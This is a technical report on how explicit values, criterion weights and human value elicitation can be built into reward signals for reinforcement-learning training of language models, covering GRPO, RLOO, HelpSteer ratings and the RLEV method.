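# Multi-objective and value-specified reward signals for training language models

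## How language models are trained on rewards, and what "value" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it first to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward is usually one number per answer, produced either by a second model that predicts how well people would like the answer or by a program that checks whether it is correct.

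Multi-objective and value-specified rewards include information that a correctness check or a learned preference score leaves out. A correctness check gives the same reward for a two-mark exam question as for a twenty-mark one. *Every Question Has Its Own Value* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix this by writing human-assigned values into the reward. A learned preference score blends accuracy, tone and caution in proportions that nobody wrote down. A developer can instead state the figures openly (what a question is worth, how much each criterion of a good answer counts, how to weigh one person's values against another's) and compute the reward from them. These figures affect the model only through ordinary reward training, which this section explains first.

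### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters.

1. Take a prompt and sample several answers to it, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, from the current policy.
2. Score each answer, which yields rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
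3. Turn each reward into an advantage $A_j$: how much better the answer scored than a baseline, such as the average of the other answers to the same prompt.
4. Change the parameters so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

The last step has a compact form, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, treats as the core of the whole family of methods:

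$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y_j$ more likely. The advantage determines whether the update moves along that direction or against it, and how far.

If every reward in a batch is positive, an update without a baseline raises the probability of every sampled answer, including the poor ones, and the better answers gain on the poor ones only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected value. Rewards affect the parameters only through the advantage $A_j$, so a weight or value that cancels out when the advantage is computed from the reward has no effect on this part of the update.

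### Two sources of a single score

People's choices are the older source of rewards for language models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the approach from control problems, where Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017, to language models in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues had people choose among four completions. Later teams had people choose between two outputs instead, first for summaries and then for general question answering, and developers went on to use the method to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

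Turning choices into scores takes a statistical model of choosing. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a relative of the models that researchers once fitted to commuters' choices of transport. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

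A gap of 0 between two answers' scores means that people choose each equally often, a gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. To build a scorer, developers take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number, the preference score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They then fit the model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over a set of recorded choices, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

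Lambert notes that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Since people in this set-up compare two answers to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, so the comparisons don't show whether one prompt matters more than another. The size of the gap between two scores measures how reliably people pick one answer over the other, not how much the choice matters. People may agree just as firmly about the better of two limericks as about the better of two answers on drug doses.

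The second source of reward is a check on the model's answer. This verifiable reward is typically 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a short program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the check runs the model's program against known input-output pairs, and some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Several earlier methods also trained models on correctness, but the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from the 2024 Tülu 3 project, in which Lambert took part. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, were the first models to use it with great success, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

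Developers now use both sources of reward to train a single model. They use checks for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and preference scores for explanations, advice and other tasks without a definite right answer. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, rely heavily on checks but still use a good deal of preference training.

### From rewards to advantages

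Early preference training mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict the baseline. Two simpler methods calculate the baseline from the other sampled answers.

REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, compares each answer with the mean of the rest:

$$A_j^{\text{RLOO}} = r_j - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i \neq j} r_i$$

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) took this estimator, RLOO, from a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues. They argued that PPO's extra components are unnecessary for language models, which are already well trained when reinforcement learning begins. In their tests, RLOO consistently outperformed PPO.

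Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they sampled 64 answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. These two steps are called group normalisation.

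If two of four answers to a prompt are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group's mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

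(Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ gets ±0.87 for GRPO.)

In this balanced case the methods differ only by a constant factor, which a change in the step size would absorb. That factor changes when the group is lopsided. In a group of 64 with half the answers correct, a correct answer gets an advantage of about 0.51 from RLOO and 1 from GRPO. If only one of the 64 is correct, that answer gets 1 from RLOO and about 7.9 from GRPO. So the lone success counts roughly twice as much as a success in the balanced group under RLOO, and nearly eight times as much under GRPO. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it favours questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. Lambert replies that the hardest questions, which only a few samples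 answer correctly, may be the ones worth learning from. Without the division, GRPO's advantage equals RLOO's up to the factor $G/(G-1)$.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any factor common to all the rewards in a group, so multiplying every reward for a question by that question's value has no effect on the advantages. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero under either method. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a common workaround, which is to delay each update until enough samples with nonzero advantages have accumulated. The model still learns nothing through a correctness reward from a question it never answers correctly, however important the question is.

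### The KL penalty

A policy that chases an imperfect score for long enough can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Ahmadian and colleagues call a restraint on this drift crucial, because the model's coherence degrades without one. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from the model it started from. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

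Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become. *DeepSeekMath* sets $\beta$ to 0.04, so an answer ten times likelier than at the start receives a penalty of about 0.09, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. RLOO subtracts this penalty from the reward, while GRPO normally keeps it as a separate term in the loss, outside the group normalisation.

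The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive from the theory of discrete choice:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. Doubling both rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the size of a reward matters only relative to the strength of the penalty. Many developers now switch the penalty off when training on verifiable rewards, probably because an exact check leaves fewer ways for a bad answer to score well.

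### Three things called "value"

In reinforcement learning, a "value" is an estimate of future reward, which PPO predicts with an additional network. Lambert remarks that papers on human feedback often use this sense and the moral one without distinguishing them. RLOO and GRPO make no such estimate, and readers can set the technical sense aside. The invented dataset records here show how the three remaining senses differ.

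The worth of a question is a number attached to a prompt:

`{"prompt": "Exam question 12: ...", "reference_answer": "77", "question_value": 5}`

It compares prompts with one another. This report writes it $v(x)$.

The weight of a criterion or an objective is a number attached to one aspect of a good answer:

`{"title": "Emergency signs", "description": "Essential: lists the signs that call for urgent care", "weight": 5}`

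The three fields follow the format in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which has a language model write a weighted checklist, or rubric, for each question. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) allows negative weights to penalize things an answer should not do, whereas in *Focal Reward* (2026) GPT-4o assigns nonnegative weights that sum to 1 for each question. A weight of 5 is therefore hard to interpret without the other weights in the same rubric.

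A moral or personal value is something that people hold, such as fairness or security:

`{"person": "P17", "most_important_first": ["security", "fairness", "freedom"]}`

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues use "value system" to mean a person's preferences among such values. A ranking of this kind contains no number that a trainer could put into a reward, so somebody has to decide how to turn it into a weight or a question value, and that decision is open to argument.

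Confusing the weight on a criterion with the worth of a question leads to mistakes, because they affect training differently. Suppose one answer is accurate but long-winded and another is brief but wrong. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on brevity, the first answer scores 0.7 and the second 0.3. If the weights are swapped, the second answer wins. Raising the worth of the question from 5 to 10 doubles both scores, so it cannot change their order. It can only change how strongly training responds to this prompt compared with others.

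### Several objectives at once

Developers who score aspects of an answer separately can use terms from multi-objective optimisation. A reward vector lists an answer's rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, one per objective. Scalarisation is any rule for reducing this vector to one number, most often the weighted sum $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_K r_K$. The objective weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ set how much each objective counts in the reduction. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where improving any objective would worsen another.

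Suppose three trained policies have average rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness of (0.9, 0.4), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6). The third is not on the Pareto front, because the second beats it on both rewards. Which of the first two is better depends on the weights. With equal weights, the first scores 0.65 and the second 0.70. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the first scores 0.80 and the second still scores 0.70. With GRPO, the effective weights may still differ from the stated ones, depending on whether the trainer normalises the rewards before or after adding them together.

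Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, objects that combining several objectives into one number forces a fixed trade-off on the policy and ignores the other trade-offs on the Pareto front. This is true of a single training run, but a developer with explicit weights can change them and train again. A preference score also combines several objectives into one number, but its weights are implicit in the labellers' choices, so nobody can look them up. To change them, a developer has to collect new comparisons or refit the scorer.

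## Collecting the values and putting them on a common scale

A developer who wants to put explicit values into a reward needs a source for them. Exam papers list a point value for each question, but most other data do not, so developers estimate the values from difficulty labels, train a model to predict them, or ask people.

### Exam marks

Exam marks are easy to collect, and people who knew the subject chose them. Yu and colleagues gathered question-and-answer pairs from exams in many subjects, mostly in Chinese, and recorded the points for each question and the total for its exam. They trained on 100,000 questions and tested on 8,000, and no exam contributed questions to both sets.

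Raw points don't compare well across exams, because some exams are out of 100 and others out of 150. Yu and colleagues therefore divide:

$$v(x) = \frac{s_{ij}}{T_i}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the number of points for question $j$ in exam $i$, and $T_i$ is the exam's total. A 10-point question has a value of 10/100 = 0.10 in a 100-point exam and 10/150, or about 0.067, in a 150-point exam. In the 150-point exam, a question would need 15 points to have a value of 0.10.

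The division treats all exams as equally important. The values in any complete exam add up to 1, whether it is a weekly vocabulary quiz or a licensing exam for nurses. Each question gets 0.2 in a quiz of five equally valued questions, but only 0.02 in a licensing exam of fifty. A developer who disagrees with this can multiply each exam's values by a weight, but someone then has to choose the weights.

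It also assumes that a setter's points reflect importance, but setters also give points for other reasons, such as how long an answer takes to write or how many steps it needs. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that points partly reflect difficulty. In all six of their runs with a plain correctness reward, the model scored 14 to 18 percentage points lower on the most valuable fifth of the questions than on the least valuable fifth. Important topics may be harder, so this doesn't prove that the points measure the wrong thing. If the goal is a high exam score, the points are the right values by definition, but the assumption matters when a developer uses them to represent importance outside the exam.

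### Difficulty as a stand-in

Many question sets have difficulty labels but no marks. Yu and colleagues tried using these labels on WebInstruct-verified, an English collection of general questions with checkable answers, sorted into five school levels. They gave each level a score, divided that score by 100, and sampled 2,000 questions from each level. The last column of the table below follows from those choices.

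| School level | Score | Value $v(x)$ | Share of the sample's total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 1 | 0.01 | 4.8% |
| Junior high school | 2 | 0.02 | 9.5% |
| Senior high school | 4 | 0.04 | 19.0% |
| University | 6 | 0.06 | 28.6% |
| PhD | 8 | 0.08 | 38.1% |

The 100 only brings the scores into roughly the same range as the exam values and is not an exam total. The order of the levels comes from the data, but the researchers chose the spacing. They made a PhD question worth eight primary-school questions, and could equally have chosen three or fifty.

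The difficulty labels can also mix several things together. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, keeps the original setter's label where there is one. Otherwise, experts grade the problem from 1 to 7, guided by the length of the reference solution and the number of tokens a language model used on the problem. A long routine calculation can therefore get a higher grade than a short problem that needs a clever idea.

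Another weakness of labels from a model is that they depend on which model produced them. *Physics-R1* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to put problems from several sources on one five-point difficulty scale, but keeps the sources' own grades in a separate field. It plots Sonnet's accuracy against the grades that Estonian competition organisers gave, since otherwise Sonnet would be tested against difficulty labels it had assigned itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) sorts unlabelled mathematics problems into four bands by how often a model gets them wrong. This is sensible for deciding which problems to train on first. If the bands were used to measure worth, however, a question would be valuable because a particular model fails it, and its value would fall as models improved.

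Even a perfect difficulty label would not measure importance. How to help someone who is choking is an easy question with a short answer, and it matters more than most olympiad problems. A developer can at least look for signs that the proposed values reflect difficulty rather than importance by correlating them with solution length and with a model's success rate.

### Predicting the marks

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on their exam data to predict the marks a setter would give a question. In the prompt, they stated the exam's total and requested the question's marks as a single number above zero and no higher than the total. On the test questions, the predictor matched the setter's mark exactly 79.5% of the time, and the correlation between predicted and true marks was 0.91. For questions without marks, they told the predictor that each came from a 100-point exam.

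A correlation of 0.91 means that a straight-line fit on the predictions accounts for about 83% of the variation in the true marks. The exact-match figure is harder to interpret, because exams often give every question in a section the same mark, and a predictor could do fairly well by learning the common ones. Both figures come from the same kind of exam the predictor learned from. The English web questions, where the predictions are needed, have no true marks to check them against. The predictor also learns exam setters' habits, including any habit of giving points for length. Still, training with either the predicted marks or the school levels gave higher value-weighted accuracy than the correctness-only baseline.

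### Rating the attributes of an answer

Marks and difficulty levels compare questions. To weigh accuracy against brevity, a developer needs numbers about answers, and the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company Nvidia are a public source of them. The guidelines for *HelpSteer* (2023) ask annotators to rate an answer on five-point scales for five attributes:

- helpfulness: how useful the answer is overall
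- correctness: whether it is factual and covers everything the prompt asked for
- coherence: whether it is consistent, easy to follow and free of repetition
- complexity: how far it goes beyond words and sentences that a child could understand
- verbosity: how wordy it is

More is better for the first three. Complexity and verbosity only describe the answer, so the developer has to decide how much of each is desirable.

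For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 0 to 4 for 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts. About 1,000 annotators in the United States did the rating through the data-labelling company Scale AI, with at least three people rating each answer. Annotators rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which helped them keep the scores consistent with each other.

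The five ratings can be used directly as a reward vector, but they overlap. Correctness has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so a developer who puts weight on both is mostly counting the same thing twice. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues combined the HelpSteer2 ratings into a single number with the formula 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. These weights are explicit, but they were picked because they best separated chosen from rejected answers on a benchmark for reward models, not because anyone had said how much each quality matters.

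Unlike preference scores, ratings can be compared across prompts. A model that predicts ratings is trained on the same 0-to-4 scale for every prompt, so an answer it scores 4 on one prompt should be better than an answer it scores 2 on another. The scores don't measure how important each prompt was to get right.

### Asking people about their values

People can also state their values directly, but they tend to answer plain questions with slogans. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed an interview to elicit more than slogans, as part of a process they call Moral Graph Elicitation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, whether it allows an intimate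 conversation is a value in this sense, but whether it is open is not.

The process runs as follows.

1. **The prompt.** The participant picks one of three difficult messages to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used.
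2. **The interview.** A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what an AI system should consider in its reply. If the participant offers a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It is trying to find out what the participant pays attention to when making such a choice.
3. **The values card.** The chatbot turns the answers into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant edits it until satisfied. "Honesty" can become several different cards: one person attends to gaps in the evidence, another to how the listener might misread the words.
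4. **The judgment of wisdom.** GPT-4 writes short stories in which somebody moves from one card's value to another's in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the character became wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters.
5. **The graph.** If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the wiser one and label it with the context.

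Klingefjord and colleagues ran this with 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Afterward, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair position.

The cards seem to apply beyond the prompts that produced them. Participants endorsed cards from a different prompt about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Relevant experience may also influence the ranking, though the evidence is limited to one value on one prompt. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more judgments came in, even though nobody had named those participants as experts.

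The fourth step looks the weakest. GPT-4 writes each story so that the change looks like a gain in wisdom, and a good enough story might persuade people of a change in either direction. Showing some participants the reverse story would be a simple way to test this. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the process is open to model bias and suggest using real people's stories instead.

The result is an ordering of cards within each context. An arrow shows that a majority found card B wiser than card A for advising someone in distress. It doesn't show how much wiser, and no arrow compares the importance of the abortion prompt with that of the homework prompt. The researchers find the winning card in each context by calculating scores with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages by their links. These scores measure a card's place in a network of votes and don't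 measure how much it should count in a reward.

Klingefjord and colleagues sketch two ways to get a reward from the graph. A trainer could identify the context of a conversation, look up the winning card, and have people or a judge model rate how well each answer follows it. This gives a usable number if somebody defines the rating scale. Or the trainer could generate an answer for each card, treat the answer from the wiser card as preferred, and fit an ordinary preference model, so the values would again be contained in a learned score. Their 2024 paper leaves the training to future work. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all three designers of the process, still describes structured models of value of this kind as "mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

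### Choosing, rating and pricing

People's choices between two answers reveal something about their values and are faster to collect than interviews, but Edelman and colleagues object that choices mix values with impulse, habit, addiction and social pressure. For example, someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the reason is ambition or other people's expectations. They also warn that when written statements of values come out of long conversations with an AI system, it is hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. The same concern applies to Moral Graph Elicitation, since a model drafts the cards.

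Choices are also only ordinal. They show that one answer is better than another but not by how much, and a reward requires cardinal information, or amounts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons of answers can always pick the best available model. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B improves the style on two others, so B wins two comparisons out of three. If the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style 0.2, A is better by 100 to 0.4. If the correction were worth 0.1, B would be better, but the recorded choices would be the same. The theorem doesn't show that ordinal data usually lead to the wrong model, and counting wins may work well enough where the improvements are of similar size.

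Direct ratings don't fully solve the problem, because an answer rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1 out of 5. Whitfill and Slocum instead ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected these prices from five labellers for over 25,000 pairs of answers, and labellers reported that each pair took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Labellers put a high price on a pair in which the worse answer was only a spreadsheet error message, and a low price on a pair in which both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly but one was a little more formal.

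Labellers didn't have to pay the sums they named, and some named larger sums than others for everything. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeller's prices by the standard deviation of that labeller's prices. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but also any real difference in how much they care.

On held-out pairs, a model trained on the prices predicted those prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Some advantage was expected, since only the first model had trained on prices. But the prices also clustered more tightly around the middle than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, which is independent evidence that Bradley-Terry scores are a poor substitute for amounts.

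*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) allows a direct comparison of ratings and choices, because its annotators rated two answers and then said which was better and by how much. The two methods mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Choices pick up differences that a five-point scale misses, so a developer who can afford both could use choices to rank the answers to a prompt and ratings or prices to compare across prompts.

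### Checks before training

Whatever their source, labels need checking before they affect a reward. The usual first check is whether different annotators agree. The HelpSteer teams use quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that one annotator rated $i$ and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each annotator used each rating just as often but rated independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A disagreement of 0 against 4 counts sixteen times as much as 0 against 1.

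The figures for HelpSteer2 show how much the result depends on cleaning:

| Stage | Correctness | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Coherence | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.342 | 0.169 | 0.293 |
| After clearer guidelines and vendor checks | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.536 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| After final filtering | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.548 | 0.428 | 0.427 |

Part of the rise in agreement came from clearer guidelines, and much of the rest came from discarding ratings. Wang and colleagues used up to five ratings per answer but kept only the three that agreed best. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, then dropped samples that still had large disagreements. In total, they discarded about half of all HelpSteer2 annotations. For the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when the researchers removed outliers,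 and to 0.878 when they also removed pairs with no clear winner. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 samples after similar filtering.

Filtering for agreement necessarily raises it, so the raw 0.489 better reflects how much people agree about which answer is better. Discarding the other ratings loses nothing if the annotators were merely careless, but if they held different values, the filter removed information that a developer specifying explicit values wanted to collect.

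Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all labels are the same. Suppose two people check 100 answers for coherence. Both pass the same 90, and each fails a different five of the rest. They agree 90% of the time, but chance would give 90.5%, so the unweighted kappa is about −0.05. For this reason *Play Favorites* (2025), which has three annotators score each answer, also reports how often all three agree, which was 81% of the time. Agreement on coherence in HelpSteer2, where the average score is 3.64 out of 4, probably looks worse than it is for the same reason.

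Annotators can agree closely within each group even when the groups judge differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI tended to call one answer "better", while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual prompts, more often gave hedged judgments. Agreement within each group was high, with kappa above 0.85. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies train their annotators differently, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Having both groups rate the same batch of prompts would help show which explanation is right before anyone puts their scores on one scale.

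Another check is to ask the same person again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people stuck to their usual choice over 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the pair. On controversial pairs they did so 86–88% of the time, though random choices between two options would also have scored over 50%. Answers were also less stable when people found the decision hard. A single survey is therefore least reliable on controversial and difficult questions, where a developer most needs to know what people value.

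Everyday preferences can be even less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers that did or did not draw on stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons and chose the same side in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The samples are small, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to use in their tests.

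When scoring the same item twice, models are usually more consistent than people. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored the sections of 50 research papers twice. The rank correlation between rounds was 0.891 for the people and 0.952 for the model. As the paper notes, a model can repeat the same bias every time, so consistency is not evidence that its labels are right.

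The last check is the spread of the values. In the exam data of Yu and colleagues, the mean value is 0.02, the value of each question in an exam of fifty equal questions, and only 1.18% of the training questions are worth more than 0.1. Most of the values are so close together that using them directly would barely distinguish one ordinary question from another, while a few outliers could have a large effect. Spread can also differ between attributes. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation of the ratings is 0.65 for coherence and 1.27 for helpfulness, so with equal weights, coherence would affect the total about half as much as helpfulness.

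## Putting a question's worth into the reward

Once every question has a value $v(x)$ on a common scale, a developer has to decide how that value enters training. The obvious rule is to pay a correct answer the value of the question and a wrong answer nothing. Yu and colleagues start from this rule in their method, which they call Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Human Values (RLEV). They write the utility of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

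$$U(x,y) = v(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}(y)$$

where the last term is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. On exam questions, a policy that maximises the average of $U$ also maximises its expected exam score.

The value $v(x)$ has to multiply the mark for correctness. Adding it to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change the best policy, which depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. Multiplying still treats all wrong answers to a question alike. A wrong drug dose and an honest "I don't know" both earn 0, so a developer who wants to distinguish them needs more than two levels of reward.

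### The floor and the cap

Yu and colleagues don't train on $U$ itself. Their reward is

$$r(x,y) = s(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}(y), \qquad s(x) = 1 + \min(\alpha\, v(x),\, 1)$$

The value factor $s(x)$ lies between 1 and 2, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the factor rises with the question's value. They settled on $\alpha = 10$, which gives these factors.

| Points out of 100 | $v(x)$ | $\alpha v(x)$ | $s(x)$ |
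|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2.0, cut to 1 | 2.0 |

A 20-point question is worth ten times as much as a 2-point question in the exam, but a correct answer to it earns only 1.67 times the reward. Questions worth 10 points or more all get the same reward multiplier.

Yu and colleagues guarantee a reward of at least 1 for any correct answer because, under $U$, a correct answer to a low-value question would earn almost nothing, which could make the model less likely to learn to answer it. They cap the reward because very large rewards on a few valuable questions could destabilise training.

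The argument for the floor is weaker than it looks. If small rewards were the whole problem, a developer could multiply every value by 50, and the three questions worth 2, 5 and 20 points would then earn 1, 2.5 and 10. What the floor really does is shrink the ratios between questions, and that changes what the model is training for. Leaving aside the few questions above the cap, the average reward splits into two parts:

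$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \Pr(\text{correct}) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(x)\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}(y)\big]$$

The left-hand part is plain accuracy. With a mean value of 0.02 and $\alpha = 10$, a perfect policy would earn 1 from accuracy and about 0.2 from value, so roughly five-sixths of the available reward does not depend on what the questions are worth. Suppose that after an update the model gets two more 2-point questions right but misses a 20-point question it used to get right. The total reward rises by 0.4, while the exam score falls by 16 points. RLEV is therefore closer to correctness training with a bonus for value than to training for the exam score.

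Raising $\alpha$ doesn't get around this. The factor reaches its cap at $v(x) = 1/\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 50$ every question worth 2 points or more would get a factor of 2, and the factor would no longer distinguish most questions from one another. A developer who wants a wider spread of factors has to raise the cap as well, and accept whatever instability comes with it.

### The push to stop

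Models trained with RLEV wrote shorter answers. Yu and colleagues explain this by deriving how the value factor affects the special token that a language model produces to end an answer.

At a given position in the answer, the model assigns a raw score $z_k$ to each token $k$ in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities $\pi_k$ of the tokens. Let $p_k$ be the chance that the finished answer will be correct if the next token is $k$. The expected reward at this point is $s(x)\sum_j \pi_j p_j$. Raising $z_k$ raises $\pi_k$ and lowers all the other probabilities in proportion, and differentiating gives

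$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = s(x)\,\pi_k\Big(p_k - \sum_j \pi_j p_j\Big)$$

So training raises a token's score if choosing that token makes a correct answer likelier than the average choice does. For the end-of-answer token $e$, the average is made up of $\pi_e p_e$ and $(1-\pi_e)\,\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average chance of a correct answer if the model carries on writing. Substituting this gives

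$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_e} = s(x)\,\pi_e(1-\pi_e)\,(p_e - \bar p)$$

Suppose the model would stop here 10% of the time. Stopping gives a correct answer 80% of the time, and continuing gives one 70% of the time. The gradient is then $0.009\,s(x)$, which is 0.0108 for a 2-point question and 0.018 for a 20-point question. If continuing instead gave a correct answer 90% of the time, the gradients would be −0.0108 and −0.018. The value factor changes how strongly the model is pushed toward or away from stopping, but not the direction, which depends only on whether stopping or continuing is more likely to lead to a correct answer.

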